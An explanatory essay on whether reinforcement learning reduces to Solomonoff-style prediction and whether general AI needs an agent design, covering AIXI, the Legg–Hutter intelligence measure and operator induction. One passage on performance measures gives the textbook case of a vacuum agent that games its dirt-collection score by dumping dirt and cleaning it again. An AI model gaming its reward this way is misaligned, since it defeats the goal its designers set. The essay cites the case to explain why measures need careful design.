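# Does reinforcement learning reduce to general-purpose learning, and does general AI need an agent design?

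## What would it mean for reinforcement learning to reduce to general learning?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the problem of using the rewards from past actions to learn how to act so that total reward is high. It is one of the main branches of machine learning, and engineers have used it to train programs that play backgammon and Go and, more recently, to train language models. Induction, an older problem in the study of intelligence, is finding regularities in data and using them to predict data not yet seen. Researchers disagree about how the two problems relate, and their disagreement has two parts.

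On one view, reinforcement learning is only a special case of general-purpose learning, because a system that can learn to predict anything can learn to predict which actions lead to reward. Adding a rule that picks the action with the highest predicted reward makes the system a reinforcement learner. In this field, an agent is a system that receives observations from an environment and chooses actions that affect it. On the same view, if the predictor does all the learning, general AI needs no agent design, and work on agents distracts from the core problem of induction.

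The computer scientist Eray Özkural argues that reinforcement learning (RL) reduces to general-purpose learning and that general AI does not need an agent design. In *Ultimate Intelligence Part III*, Özkural (2017) gives a recipe for turning RL into prediction and concludes that an agent's intelligence comes entirely from inductive inference, not from its rule for choosing actions. He had already reached the second claim on other grounds in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011), where he leaves autonomy out of his axioms for general intelligence because he does not regard a goal-driven or RL design as essential to intelligence.

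The claim that reinforcement learning (RL) reduces to general-purpose learning is separate from the claim that general AI needs no agent design, and the usual inference from the first to the second is weak. Even if RL does reduce to general learning, someone who wants a machine to run a laboratory must still decide what counts as reward, how far ahead the machine should look and when it should try something new. The reduction leaves those decisions to be made outside the predictor. If general intelligence includes competence at running a laboratory, somebody has to design an agent, however simple, so the first claim can be true while the second is false. Conversely, RL might not reduce to general learning, and general AI might still not need RL, if answering hard questions well is enough to count as general.

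Agency also does not have to be based on reward. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) defines a universal system that learns to act by imitating what the world would have produced in its place. The framework allows for utility maximization but does not define purpose that way. A reader who accepts this proposal could keep the agent without using RL as its foundation.

### Three learning problems on one hillside

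In *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, Barto and Dietterich use the example of a person looking for phone reception where coverage is poor. Small changes to this example give the three learning problems that matter here.

In supervised learning, the learner receives a list of places with the signal strength at each and must estimate the strength at other places. Formally, it receives pairs (x, y), where a fixed probability distribution D generates the inputs x. It looks for a function h that minimizes the expected loss, where the loss penalizes the gap between h(x) and the true y. Places that D generates more often count for more in the expected loss.

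In sequence prediction, the learner might be a passenger on a bus whose phone logs a 1 each minute it has a usable signal and a 0 each minute it does not. The task is to give the probability that the next entry will be a 1, given the record so far. The passenger does not steer the bus, just as the supervised learner did not choose the places on its list. Both are cases of passive learning, in which the learner has no influence on which data arrive. Aslanides (2016) points out in *AIXIJS* that researchers typically frame machine learning in terms of passive tasks.

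The problem becomes RL when the caller gets off the bus and no longer has a list. From each reading, the caller learns how good the signal is at the present spot, but not where the best spot is or which way to walk. Barto and Dietterich name two differences from supervised learning. The caller chooses the places, so they don't come from a fixed distribution, and the goal is to find the single best place rather than to predict the signal everywhere. So a map with wrong values almost everywhere is good enough for the caller if its highest point is in the right place.

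Most RL problems also extend over time, and this calls for a little vocabulary. The environment is everything outside the agent. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a number, the reward. A policy is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each action, from the history so far. The return is the total reward from a given moment on, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

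G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose the caller stands at the foot of a hill with one bar of signal. The top has four bars, but the one-minute climb has no signal. If the reward each minute is the number of bars and γ is 0.9, staying put for three minutes yields 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Climbing and then staying at the top yields 0 + 3.6 + 3.24 = 6.84, although its first reward is lower.

The action value is the return expected after taking a given action and then following a given policy. Climbing is worth 6.84 to a caller who then stays at the top, but only 0 + 3.6 + 0.81 = 4.41 to one who turns back down after one minute there. The signal at a place depends only on the hillside, whereas the value of an action also depends on what the learner will do later. So if we treat action values as the answers in a supervised problem, those answers change as the learner improves.

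### A problem or a set of methods

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on RL, say the term refers to a problem, a class of methods that work well on it, and the field that studies both. They add that many confusions come from failing to distinguish the problem from the methods. The blogger Nostalgebraist wrote in 2020 that RL is "not a technique" but a problem statement, and almost the most general one possible for any task.

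Barto and Dietterich describe three quite different approaches to reinforcement learning. A program can adjust its policy directly, in whatever direction raises reward. It can learn the values of actions and then pick the action with the highest value. Or it can learn a model of the environment. Each step supplies a training example of what followed which action, and ordinary supervised learning fits the model to these examples. Dynamic programming, which calculates the values of states from the values of the states that follow them, then derives a policy from the model. Much of a model-based system is therefore supervised learning. A researcher who has that approach in mind may find it obvious that reinforcement learning reduces to general learning, while one who has direct policy adjustment in mind may find the claim bizarre. But these are impressions of methods, and they leave open whether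 the problem itself reduces.

The term "reinforcement learning" can also be used too broadly. The essay *Reinforcement learning and linguistic convention* starts from Sutton and Barto's definition but extends "actions" to include cognitive ones, such as forming or updating a representation. This definition covers any technique that works from concrete feedback, such as a game score or the accuracy of a prediction. A program trained only to predict would then be doing RL, and the claim that RL is a special case of learning would become something close to its opposite, that learning is a special case of RL. The original claim has definite content only if RL means the kind of problem in the hillside example, where the learner's actions influence both its rewards and its data.

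### Solomonoff induction

"General learning" needs a definite meaning too. The most precise candidate is the theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of mathematical AI, published in 1964. It addresses the passenger's problem, predicting the next bit of a sequence, and is meant to work for any source of bits that a computer could simulate.

Every program that prints bits on a fixed universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, is a hypothesis about where the data come from. A program ℓ bits long receives the weight 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit, so each extra bit halves the weight. The theory uses a code in which no program is the beginning of another. This keeps the weights from adding up to more than one, so they behave like probabilities.

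The next step is to mix the hypotheses. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the standard formula. The probability of a string x is

M(x) = sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x

and the probability that the next bit is b is M(xb) / M(x), where xb is the string x with b added at the end. Programs that contradict the data drop out of the sum, and the survivors vote in proportion to their weights.

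For example, suppose the record so far is 0101 and only two programs fit it. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 forever, and the other is 14 bits long and prints 0101 and then only ones. The shorter program gets 2⁴ = 16 times as much weight as the longer one, so the predicted probability that the next bit is 0 is 16/17, or about 94 percent. If the next bit is 0, the longer program no longer fits the record.

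Why should anyone trust the resulting predictions? The main reason is a theorem, which came late: according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Solomonoff gave a first error estimate 14 years after the theory itself. Let μ be the true source, which may be random so long as a program can compute its probabilities, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest such program. At each step, take the gap between the probability that M gives to a 1 and the probability that μ gives to it, and square the gap. In the form that appears in *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020), the expected sum of these squares, over the whole infinite future, is at most

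K(μ) · ln(2) / 2.

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) sets out the reasoning behind the bound for mixtures of this kind. If the mixture contains the true source with weight w, it gives every string at least w times the probability that the source gives it. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. The mixture's total log loss therefore exceeds the true source's by at most −log w on any string, however long. With a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), the excess is at most K(μ) bits, and a standard inequality between log loss and squared error converts this into a bound on squared error.

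The figure is small in practice. For a source with a 400-bit description, the sum of squared errors is at most about 139. The expected number of times the predicted probability is off by more than 0.1 is therefore below 14,000, however long the sequence runs.

But no program can carry out this scheme. Computing M exactly would require knowing which programs will ever print the observed string, and no general procedure can distinguish a slow program from one that will run for ever without printing it. A cleverer design would not help, because every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. Sterkenburg traces the argument for this to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor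 never learns it.

Computable functions can still approximate M ever more closely, but there is no general guarantee of how close they are at a given moment. Leonid Levin's search procedure runs all candidate programs in parallel, gives shorter ones more time and doubles the time limit until it finds a solution. Özkural calculates that for a 400-bit source, the search would take on the order of 2⁴⁰⁰ times the running time of the solution, which he calls "quite impossible in the observed universe".

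Sterkenburg also has a reservation about the word "universal". The guarantee covers only computable sources, and the claim that nature never produces anything else is itself an inductive assumption that is hard to evaluate. That seems right, but it does little to weaken the comparison with RL, because the ideal agents in the literature, such as Marcus Hutter's AIXI, are defined using the same assumption about their environments. A more important problem is that nobody can run the general learner in its exact form.

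### Three strengths of reduction

A reduction solves one problem by turning it into instances of another and using a solver for those. For example, finding the median of a list reduces to sorting, because the median is the middle entry of the sorted list. *On Reductions and Representations of Learning Problems in Euclidean Spaces* (2024) describes reductions in complexity theory, where they help define classes of problems such as P and NP, and in machine learning, where people use them whenever they translate a problem into one that already has a solution.

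A reduction between learning problems can use data efficiently but take too much computing time, or the reverse. *Learning Reductions that Really Work* (Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues, 2015) therefore lists good statistical performance and good computational performance as separate requirements. The claim that RL reduces to prediction could then have three strengths: that RL problems can be translated into prediction problems, that the translation also has good statistical performance, or that it has both good statistical and good computational performance.

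1. In expression: one can restate any RL problem as a set of prediction problems, such that correct answers to them would yield a good policy. This leaves open how anyone would come by the answers.
2. In data: a learner can also solve the restated problem from roughly as much experience as the original requires, without a many-fold increase.
3. In computation: an efficient solver for the prediction problems gives an efficient solver for the RL problem. "Efficient" normally means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

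The phone example shows how a reduction can restate a problem correctly but require much more data to solve it. If coverage along a street of 1,024 houses stops after one particular house, a caller who chooses where to stand can find the edge in ten readings by halving the remaining stretch each time. The task can be correctly restated as supervised learning from readings at randomly chosen doors, and a complete set of readings would answer the question. But to locate the edge exactly, the learner needs readings from the houses immediately on either side of it, which takes about 1,500 random readings on average. The calculation is trivial with either method, so the added difficulty comes entirely from needing more experience.

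Solomonoff induction has the opposite imbalance. For the 400-bit source, it needs only a modest amount of data, but the search for the right program would outlast the universe. A proof that some RL problem reduces to Solomonoff induction may therefore be sound without giving an engineer anything to build.

Most of the disagreement about the first claim comes from conflating these stronger and weaker versions of it. Barto and Dietterich say that there is in general no way to convert an RL task into a supervised one. Özkural's 2017 paper contains a proposition that a general form of RL does reduce to a general form of supervised learning. These claims are largely about different things, even though they seem to contradict each other. Özkural's construction turns a history of actions and rewards into question-and-answer pairs about cumulative reward, roughly half a million of them for a history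 of 1,000 steps. It shows that one can restate the problem with a tolerable amount of bookkeeping and no additional experience. Barto and Dietterich's reasons are that the goal is to find the best action rather than to reconstruct a function, and that the learner's own choices determine which data it sees. These reasons count against a reduction in data and against treating the choice of action as part of supervised learning. They do not rule out a restatement, and their chapter itself describes fitting a function to observed rewards and then searching for its maximum.

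Özkural then infers that induction supplies all the intelligence in an agent. A restatement is not enough to support that inference. He would also need to show that gathering the right experience and working out the best action take little further effort once the predictor is in place, and his proposition covers neither.

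## Why did AI come to define intelligence through agents?

Özkural's conclusion conflicts with the definition of AI that many students learn first. More than 600 universities and colleges adopted the first edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The second edition defines AI as the study of agents that receive percepts from an environment and perform actions. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, similarly defines it as the study of intelligent computational agents.

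Russell and Norvig sort earlier definitions of AI by whether they concern thought or behaviour, and by whether they measure success against people or against an ideal. A researcher can try to build a system that thinks like a person, behaves enough like one to pass the Turing test, reasons correctly by the laws of logic, or acts rationally, which means acting to get the best expected outcome. They choose rational action, partly because it covers more than logic does. Drawing correct conclusions often helps an agent act well, but in many situations no action is provably correct and the agent must still act. Some good actions involve no inference, as when a person jerks a hand away from a hot stove. Rational action also has a clear standard that applies anywhere, whereas human behaviour is largely the product of evolution in one environment.

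AI also turned to agents for a practical reason. The field had split into subfields such as vision, planning and reasoning, which worked largely in isolation. When researchers tried to build complete agents, the best known of which is a system called SOAR, they found that the parts did not work together. Vision and speech systems cannot deliver perfectly reliable reports, so a planner that assumes perfect reports is of little use when it relies on a camera. Building whole agents also brought AI into closer contact with control theory and economics, which study agents too.

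This seems to be the strongest part of the case for defining intelligence through agents. A predictor cannot weight its errors by importance unless somebody specifies what the predictions are for. The phone caller on the hillside needed a map whose highest point was in the right place, and we know that only because we know what the caller wanted.

### The textbook's framework

Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A percept is what the agent perceives at one moment, and the percept sequence is everything it has perceived so far. The agent function, which RL researchers call a policy, assigns an action to every possible percept sequence. The agent program is the code that implements the function on a physical machine.

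The chapter *Intelligent Agents*, from a later edition, illustrates the difference with a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It perceives which square it is in and whether that square is dirty. One possible agent function is to suck if there is dirt and otherwise move to the other square. A table of this function needs a row for every percept sequence, and there are 4^T sequences of length T, but a program for it takes only three lines. In the first edition's version of the chapter, Russell and Norvig (1995) estimate that the table for a chess-playing agent would need about 35¹⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. They see the key challenge for AI as producing rational behaviour from a small program instead of a vast table.

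To say which agent function is best, someone has to supply a performance measure, which scores the sequence of states that the environment goes through. It is easy to choose a bad measure. If a vacuum cleaner is scored on the amount of dirt it collects, it can maximize its score by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Awarding a point for each clean square at each time step works better. For each percept sequence, a rational agent chooses the action that maximizes its expected score, given those percepts and any knowledge its designers built in.

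Rationality in this sense does not require knowing the future. A pedestrian who crosses a clear street acts rationally even if a door falls off a passing airliner and kills him. Crossing without looking is irrational because looking first would have improved the expected outcome. The definition therefore covers actions taken to gather information.

The right design depends on the environment. Russell and Norvig ask, among other things, whether the agent can observe the full state, whether other agents are present, whether outcomes are random and whether the agent knows the rules. For the dispute about prediction, the most important question is whether one decision affects later ones. In an episodic environment it doesn't, so a machine that inspects parts on an assembly line can judge each part by itself. In a sequential environment, such as chess or driving, a decision can affect everything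 that follows. Medical diagnosis is episodic if the task is to name a disease from a list of symptoms, but sequential if the system also proposes tests and monitors the treatment. Supervised learning fits the episodic version well, so whether diagnosis looks like a prediction problem depends on how much of the job we include.

Agent programs also differ in how much they compute. A simple reflex agent responds only to the current percept, like a driver who brakes on seeing brake lights. A model-based agent keeps track of things it cannot currently see. A goal-based agent uses its model to find actions that lead to a goal. A utility-based agent puts a number on how desirable each outcome is, which lets it trade speed against safety.

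Any of these agents can learn, and the textbook's design for a learning agent bears directly on Özkural's claim. It has four parts:

- The performance element chooses the actions.
- The learning element improves the performance element.
- The critic judges how well the agent is doing by a fixed standard, which comes from outside the agent.
- The problem generator suggests actions that will lead to new and informative experiences.

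In Russell and Norvig's design, the agent can learn how the world changes and what its own actions do just by checking its predictions against experience. An inductive learner could do all of that. But the percept of a checkmate doesn't indicate that checkmate is good, so the critic has to supply that information. On its own, the performance element would keep choosing whatever already looked best, so the design includes a problem generator to seek new experience. Prediction therefore accounts for much of the learning, but the standard of success and the search for new experience belong to separate components.

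### A tool or a requirement?

In both versions of the chapter, Russell and Norvig describe the agent as "a tool for analyzing systems" and do not claim that AI must consist of agents. They also deny that the concept divides the world into agents and non-agents. They write that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that displays 4 when it perceives "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. In the second edition, they present the focus on rational action as a view that they "adopt".

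Russell and Norvig also define AI as the study of agents and its job as the design of agent programs. The most natural reading is that they treat the concept of an agent as a tool and recommend, with reasons, organizing the field around it. That leaves room for intelligent systems where little is gained by describing them as agents. Citing the textbook as proof that general AI needs an agent design therefore overstates their claim.

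### AIXI

The definition of a rational agent leaves open what the agent should believe about an environment it has never met. Marcus Hutter filled this gap with Solomonoff's theory of prediction. His ideal agent, AIXI, the subject of *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, treats every program as a hypothesis about how the environment responds to actions. If the agent has taken k − 1 actions so far and its life ends at step m, its next action is

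aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

where a stands for an action, o for an observation and r for a reward. The formula is easiest to understand from right to left.

- Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)) adds up the weights of all programs q that would produce exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ in response to the actions a₁ to aₘ. The weights are the same as in Solomonoff induction.
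- [rₖ + … + rₘ] is the total reward from now until the end in one imagined future.
- Σ(oₘrₘ) adds up the results over everything the environment might return at the last step, and max(aₘ) picks the best last action. Such pairs alternate all the way back to the present, because the agent will see the result of each action before it chooses the next.
- arg max(aₖ) returns the action that achieves the highest value, and the agent takes it.

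The weights do not need to add up to one, because dividing them all by the same number does not change which action ranks highest.

To see what the alternation does, suppose that an agent can pull a left or a right lever and that only two programs fit its history. The left lever gives a reward of 0.5 every time in both programs. The right lever gives no reward in the 4-bit program and a reward of 1 in the 6-bit program. The programs' weights are 1/16 and 1/64, so the odds are four to one that the right lever gives no reward.

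With one step left, the left lever is worth 0.5 and the right lever only 0.2, so AIXI pulls the left one. With ten steps left, pulling the left lever every time earns 5. Trying the right lever once shows which program is true. The agent then has a 0.2 probability of earning 10 in all, and a 0.8 probability of earning nothing on the first pull and 4.5 from the other nine. The average is 5.6, so AIXI tries the right lever first. The formula has no separate rule for exploration. Trying the unknown lever is worthwhile because later choices can depend on the result.

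Hutter's construction is probably the best argument that agency and induction belong in one theory, but it also shows how much of that theory is not induction. Only the last sum comes from Solomonoff. Everything to the left of it concerns choice, and would take a great deal of computing even if the last sum were given. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture*, Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu describe the theory as a formal model of what AI should be building, far from a blueprint, and point out that no program can compute the optimal action in the general case.

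### The Legg–Hutter measure

Shane Legg and Hutter turned this theory of an ideal agent into a score for any agent. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version is

Υ(π) = sum of 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ) over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent's policy, and K(μ) is, as before, the length of the shortest program for μ. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. The sum includes only environments whose total reward is at most 1, so no single environment can dominate the sum with very large rewards.

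The measure is attractive because it makes no reference to human beings and ignores how an agent works inside, so it scores a neural network and a set of hand-written rules by the same standard. It also covers prediction, since some of the environments reward correct guesses about a sequence. Legg and Hutter also wanted the definition to serve as a practical test, but it is less successful as one. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that the score is only asymptotically computable, so a program can approach it in the limit but cannot calculate it exactly. A practical test therefore has to use an approximation.

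A more basic difficulty concerns the weights. Suppose there are two environments, a maze with a 3-bit program and a weight of 1/8, and an exam that rewards correct proofs, with a 5-bit program and a weight of 1/32. Agent one earns 0.8 in the maze and 0.4 in the exam, so it scores 0.8/8 + 0.4/32 = 0.1125. Agent two earns 0.5 and 1.0, and scores about 0.094. Agent one counts as more intelligent because the maze has four times the exam's weight.

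But the length of a program depends on the reference machine, the universal computer on which the programs run. On a machine with built-in instructions for logic, the exam might need only 3 bits and the maze 5, which would reverse the agents' order even though they behave exactly as before.

| | Reward in maze | Reward in exam | Score if the maze has the shorter program | Score if the exam has the shorter program |
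|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent one | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1125 | 0.075 |
| Agent two | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.094 | 0.141 |

### How much the reference machine matters

Solomonoff induction also depends on the reference machine, but the effect on its total error is limited. Switching machines changes the length of the shortest program for any data by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. If the constant is 100 bits, the bound on the sum of squared errors over the infinite future rises by about 35. The predictor keeps receiving data whatever it expected, and the data correct its predictions.

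In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter show that an agent has no such protection. For any computable policy, such as never touching the controls, every environment has a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows the policy but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. On a reference machine where the twins have much shorter programs than the originals, AIXI's prior (the set of weights it starts with) favors the twins. AIXI then expects no further reward if it departs from the policy, so it sticks to the policy as long as it expects more than a negligible reward from doing so. While it does, it never observes anything that could distinguish a twin from the original, so its mistaken belief is never corrected.

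Any computable policy can score close to the maximum on the Legg–Hutter measure if the reference machine is chosen to suit it. An AIXI that uses a badly chosen machine can score close to the minimum when measured with another machine. In the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Hutter's earlier proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal therefore doesn't distinguish it from other policies. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory relative to the choice of machine.

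There is no agreed test of which machines are natural, which limits the reasonable defense that these machines are contrived and we should use a natural one. The reversal in the maze and the exam also needed only a modest change of machine. The measure still works when one agent does better in nearly every environment, because the weights then hardly matter. But when two agents have different strengths, their ranking may depend as much on the machine as on the agents.

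*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports Legg and Hutter's aim of relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine for measuring simplicity, their measure would still need an argument that success in simple environments should count for more.

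Leike and Hutter's result also bears on whether RL reduces to induction. Solomonoff's guarantee applies to passive learning, but an agent can contain the same predictor and still have no guarantee of good results, because its actions determine which of its beliefs it tests.

### Expert systems, theorem provers and clocks

Another objection is that the Legg–Hutter measure leaves out systems that seem intelligent to some degree but do not pursue reward. MYCIN, an expert system from the 1970s with about 450 rules, diagnosed blood infections as well as some experts and considerably better than junior doctors. It gave advice and had no goals of its own. Theorem provers are another example, since they output a proof and then stop.

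The usual reply is that these systems are agents with very simple actions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, Poole and Mackworth count thermostats, teams of robots and society as agents, along with a diagnostic advising system that perceives and acts through people. Russell and Norvig go further in the first edition of their textbook, treating a clock as a degenerate agent that does the right thing without perceiving anything.

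If input counts as sensing and output counts as acting, then every program is an agent, as Gini (2019) observes in *Introduction to Intelligent Agents*. General AI must then be an agent, but only because it must be a program, which nobody in the dispute denies. The disagreement is about whether general AI needs goals, planning and exploration, and the broad definition gives no reason to include any of them. So the reply does make the word "agent" uninformative, at least for this purpose. Poole and Mackworth describe a narrower kind of agent, which they call purposive if it prefers some states of the world to others and acts to bring about the ones it prefers. Even then, they treat purposiveness as a modelling assumption that may or may not suit a given case.

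Calling a theorem prover an agent doesn't give it a sensible score either. If the maze is the simpler environment, a perfect prover that earns 1.0 in the exam and nothing in the maze scores 1/32, or about 0.031. A clumsy maze-runner that earns 0.3 in the maze and cannot prove anything scores 0.0375, so it ranks as more intelligent than the prover.

Legg and Hutter could accept this, since a system that only proves theorems is not generally intelligent. A harder case is a system that can answer any question, including how to get out of the maze, but never makes a move. It would score almost nothing until someone wrote a short loop that requests the next step and carries it out. Its score would then jump, although it contained no new knowledge. On the Legg–Hutter definition, the loop has made the whole system far more intelligent. Someone who thinks the intelligence was there before the loop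 needs another definition, and Özkural builds his on induction.

### Does reward capture every goal?

The measure also assumes that rewards can express any goal an agent might have. Some of the researchers who doubt this are in the agent-first camp themselves. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) want RL to become the science of intelligent agents, because RL covers the whole problem of a goal-directed agent in an uncertain environment. They think three of the field's habits hinder this.

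One habit in RL is to model environments and neglect agents. RL has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, in which the current state contains everything relevant to the next state and reward. It has no standard model of an agent, even though agents are central to the field. An agent could run Q-learning, a popular algorithm that learns action values, but Q-learning does not describe agents in general. The Legg–Hutter measure has the same imbalance, since it specifies a whole class of environments but treats the agent only as a rule from histories to actions. Defining intelligence through agents has so far given designers less guidance about agents than they might expect.

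Abel and colleagues also object to treating learning as the search for a solution, after which the learner can stop. That view suits backgammon, where a program can in principle reach optimal play. They would rather study agents that never stop adapting.

The remaining claim they challenge is the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. They rely on a theorem by Michael Bowling and colleagues (2023), which treats a goal as a set of preferences among outcomes. Under the theorem, a reward that depends only on the current state and action can represent those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth concerns how preferences treat delay.

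Two of the axioms exclude goals that people seem to have. Completeness requires a person to prefer one of any two outcomes or value them exactly equally. Someone who regards happiness and justice as incomparable violates it. Independence requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when we mix both with the same third gamble. The economist Maurice Allais devised a case in which many people violate it. They prefer a certain million dollars to an 89 percent chance of one million, a 10 percent chance of five million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10 percent chance of five million to an 11 percent chance of one million. Let u(1) and u(5) be the values of one and five million, with nothing worth 0. The first choice requires 0.11 · u(1) to be greater than 0.10 · u(5), and the second requires it to be smaller, so no assignment of values fits both.

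One can answer that such preferences are mistakes that a well-designed machine should not have. That is a reasonable position about risk, but it is less convincing about justice and happiness. Abel and colleagues do not propose giving up reward, but they want researchers to know what they exclude when they write a reward function and to consider other ways of describing goals. David Silver, Richard Sutton and colleagues are more confident in reward, and have argued that maximizing it is enough to produce intelligence.

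Rewards in the Legg–Hutter measure can depend on the whole history, so they are more flexible than those in Bowling's theorem. But V is still the expected value of a single reward total, so the completeness and independence axioms still apply. Legg and Hutter define intelligence in words as the ability to achieve goals, but their formula counts only goals that a reward total can represent.

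## Why do some hold that induction, not agency, is the core of intelligence?

The induction-first view starts from Ray Solomonoff's goal for AI, which was a machine that could solve very difficult problems much better or faster than people can. Özkural quotes him as hoping it would explain how quantum mechanics relates to general relativity, find cures for cancer and AIDS, and discover better superconductors. He was not particularly interested in simulating human behaviour.

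A machine that only answered questions could do most of this, and Solomonoff could leave testing the proposed cure to the scientists.

### Solomonoff's Alpha

In 2002, Solomonoff described a system, which Özkural calls Alpha, meant to work toward this aim. His abstract in *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff* presents it as a "Scientist's Assistant" for many areas of science and mathematics. It would begin with two broad kinds of problem. In an inversion problem, the system must find an input that produces a known result, as when it solves an equation or proves a theorem. In a time-limited optimization problem, it must find the best result it can by a deadline. Solomonoff's example is designing, within six months, a car that meets certain specifications at the lowest cost.

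The system works in a cycle:

1. It starts with a small set of problem-solving techniques, including Levin's search.
2. When it receives a problem, it estimates how likely each technique is to be the best one for that problem, and uses these probabilities to guide its attempts.
3. After solving the problem, it revises the probabilities and changes, adds or deletes techniques.
4. It then receives a harder problem.

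Revising the probabilities is itself a problem of inductive inference, so Alpha can treat its own improvement as one more problem to solve. Alpha therefore relies heavily on induction. But Solomonoff also lists inductive inference as an example of time-limited optimization, because in practice it means searching for the best model in the time available. Even in this design, prediction is hard to separate from the search for a best option.

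Solomonoff's ideal predictor cannot be computed, but he did not consider this a practical obstacle. In *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, he compares approximating it to finding the shortest route through a large number of cities. We may never know how far our best route is from the shortest possible one, but we can always tell which of two routes is shorter. Similarly, we can tell which of two approximations to the predictor is better.

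That answers the worry about exactness, but not the one about time. Solomonoff relies on training to shorten the search. Levin's search takes about t/p to find a solution, where t is the time needed to generate and test it and p is the probability the system assigned it beforehand. If training on earlier problems raises p from one in a million to one in a thousand, the search takes a thousandth as long.

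### Özkural's axioms

Özkural believes that Solomonoff's work amounts to a set of axioms for AI. In 2011 he listed them, and added one from his own experiments and one that he calls entirely optional:

- **AI0:** The system has a universal computer.
- **AI1:** It can learn any solution that a program for that computer can express.
- **AI2:** It makes probabilistic predictions, using Bayes' theorem.
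- **AI3:** Its learning includes a principle of induction, namely Occam's razor.
- **AI4:** It uses previous experience to speed up later predictions.
- **AI5 (optional):** Its design makes self-improvement feasible in realistic conditions.

Özkural keeps AI0 for historical reasons, although it is redundant because a system that satisfies AI1 must also satisfy AI0. The list reflects his conviction that we cannot imagine intelligence without any ability to predict, since purely random behaviour is clearly not intelligent.

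He added AI4 after testing a system that reuses what it has learned. It solved six simple problems in 245 seconds, compared with 7,150 seconds when it could not learn from one problem to the next. For one problem, a program to compute the fourth power of a number, it wrote a squaring function and applied it twice. Reusing code this way made the search 272 times faster. In theory, each bit of a solution that the system already knows can halve the search, so just eight known bits can shorten it by a factor of up to 256, which is close to the measured speedup.

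An induction-first researcher badly needs this speed-up, because an unaided search for a 400-bit source would outlast the universe.

None of the axioms concerns goals or actions. Özkural deliberately leaves out autonomy, human-like behaviour and a robotic body. He also doubts that researchers understand whether systems with built-in goals suit all practical purposes, and expects experiments to settle this.

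This position is coherent, but the axioms are not independent evidence for it. Özkural describes them as the conditions for the kind of general learning that Solomonoff induction achieves. Solomonoff induction is a theory of passive prediction, so we would expect its conditions not to include acting. Someone who started from AIXI could write an equally tidy list that included exploration.

### Operator induction

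Özkural's model of general intelligence is operator induction, the most flexible form of Solomonoff's theory. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2008), Solomonoff describes a learner that receives unordered pairs of questions and answers and must assign probabilities to possible answers to a new question. For example, each question can be a description of a mushroom, and its answer whether the mushroom is poisonous. The pairs can also be numbers and the values of a function, or sentences and text.

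An operator is a program O that gives a probability O(a | q) to each possible answer a to a question q. After n pairs, operator number j has the score

ψⱼ = 2^(−ℓ(Oⱼ)) · Oⱼ(a₁ | q₁) · Oⱼ(a₂ | q₂) · … · Oⱼ(aₙ | qₙ)

where ℓ(Oⱼ) is its length in bits. The opening factor favours short operators, and the others favour operators that gave high probabilities to the correct answers. The goodness of fit, Ψ, is the sum of the scores of all the operators the system has found. To answer a new question, the system averages the operators' predictions and gives each a weight of ψⱼ/Ψ.

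Suppose a system has found two operators for predicting whether a mushroom is poisonous. The first is 6 bits long and gives every mushroom a 0.5 probability of being poisonous. The second is 9 bits long and uses a cap rule, which gives red-capped mushrooms a 0.9 probability of being poisonous and brown-capped ones a 0.9 probability of being edible. Every mushroom in the data fits the cap rule. The system must now predict whether a new mushroom with a red cap is poisonous.

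| Mushrooms in the data | Goodness of fit Ψ | Weight of the cap rule | Probability that the new mushroom is poisonous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0176 | 11% | 54% |
| 4 | 0.0023 | 57% | 73% |
| 10 | 0.0007 | 98% | 89% |

The system starts out favouring the shorter operator, but ten examples are enough to overcome the three extra bits.

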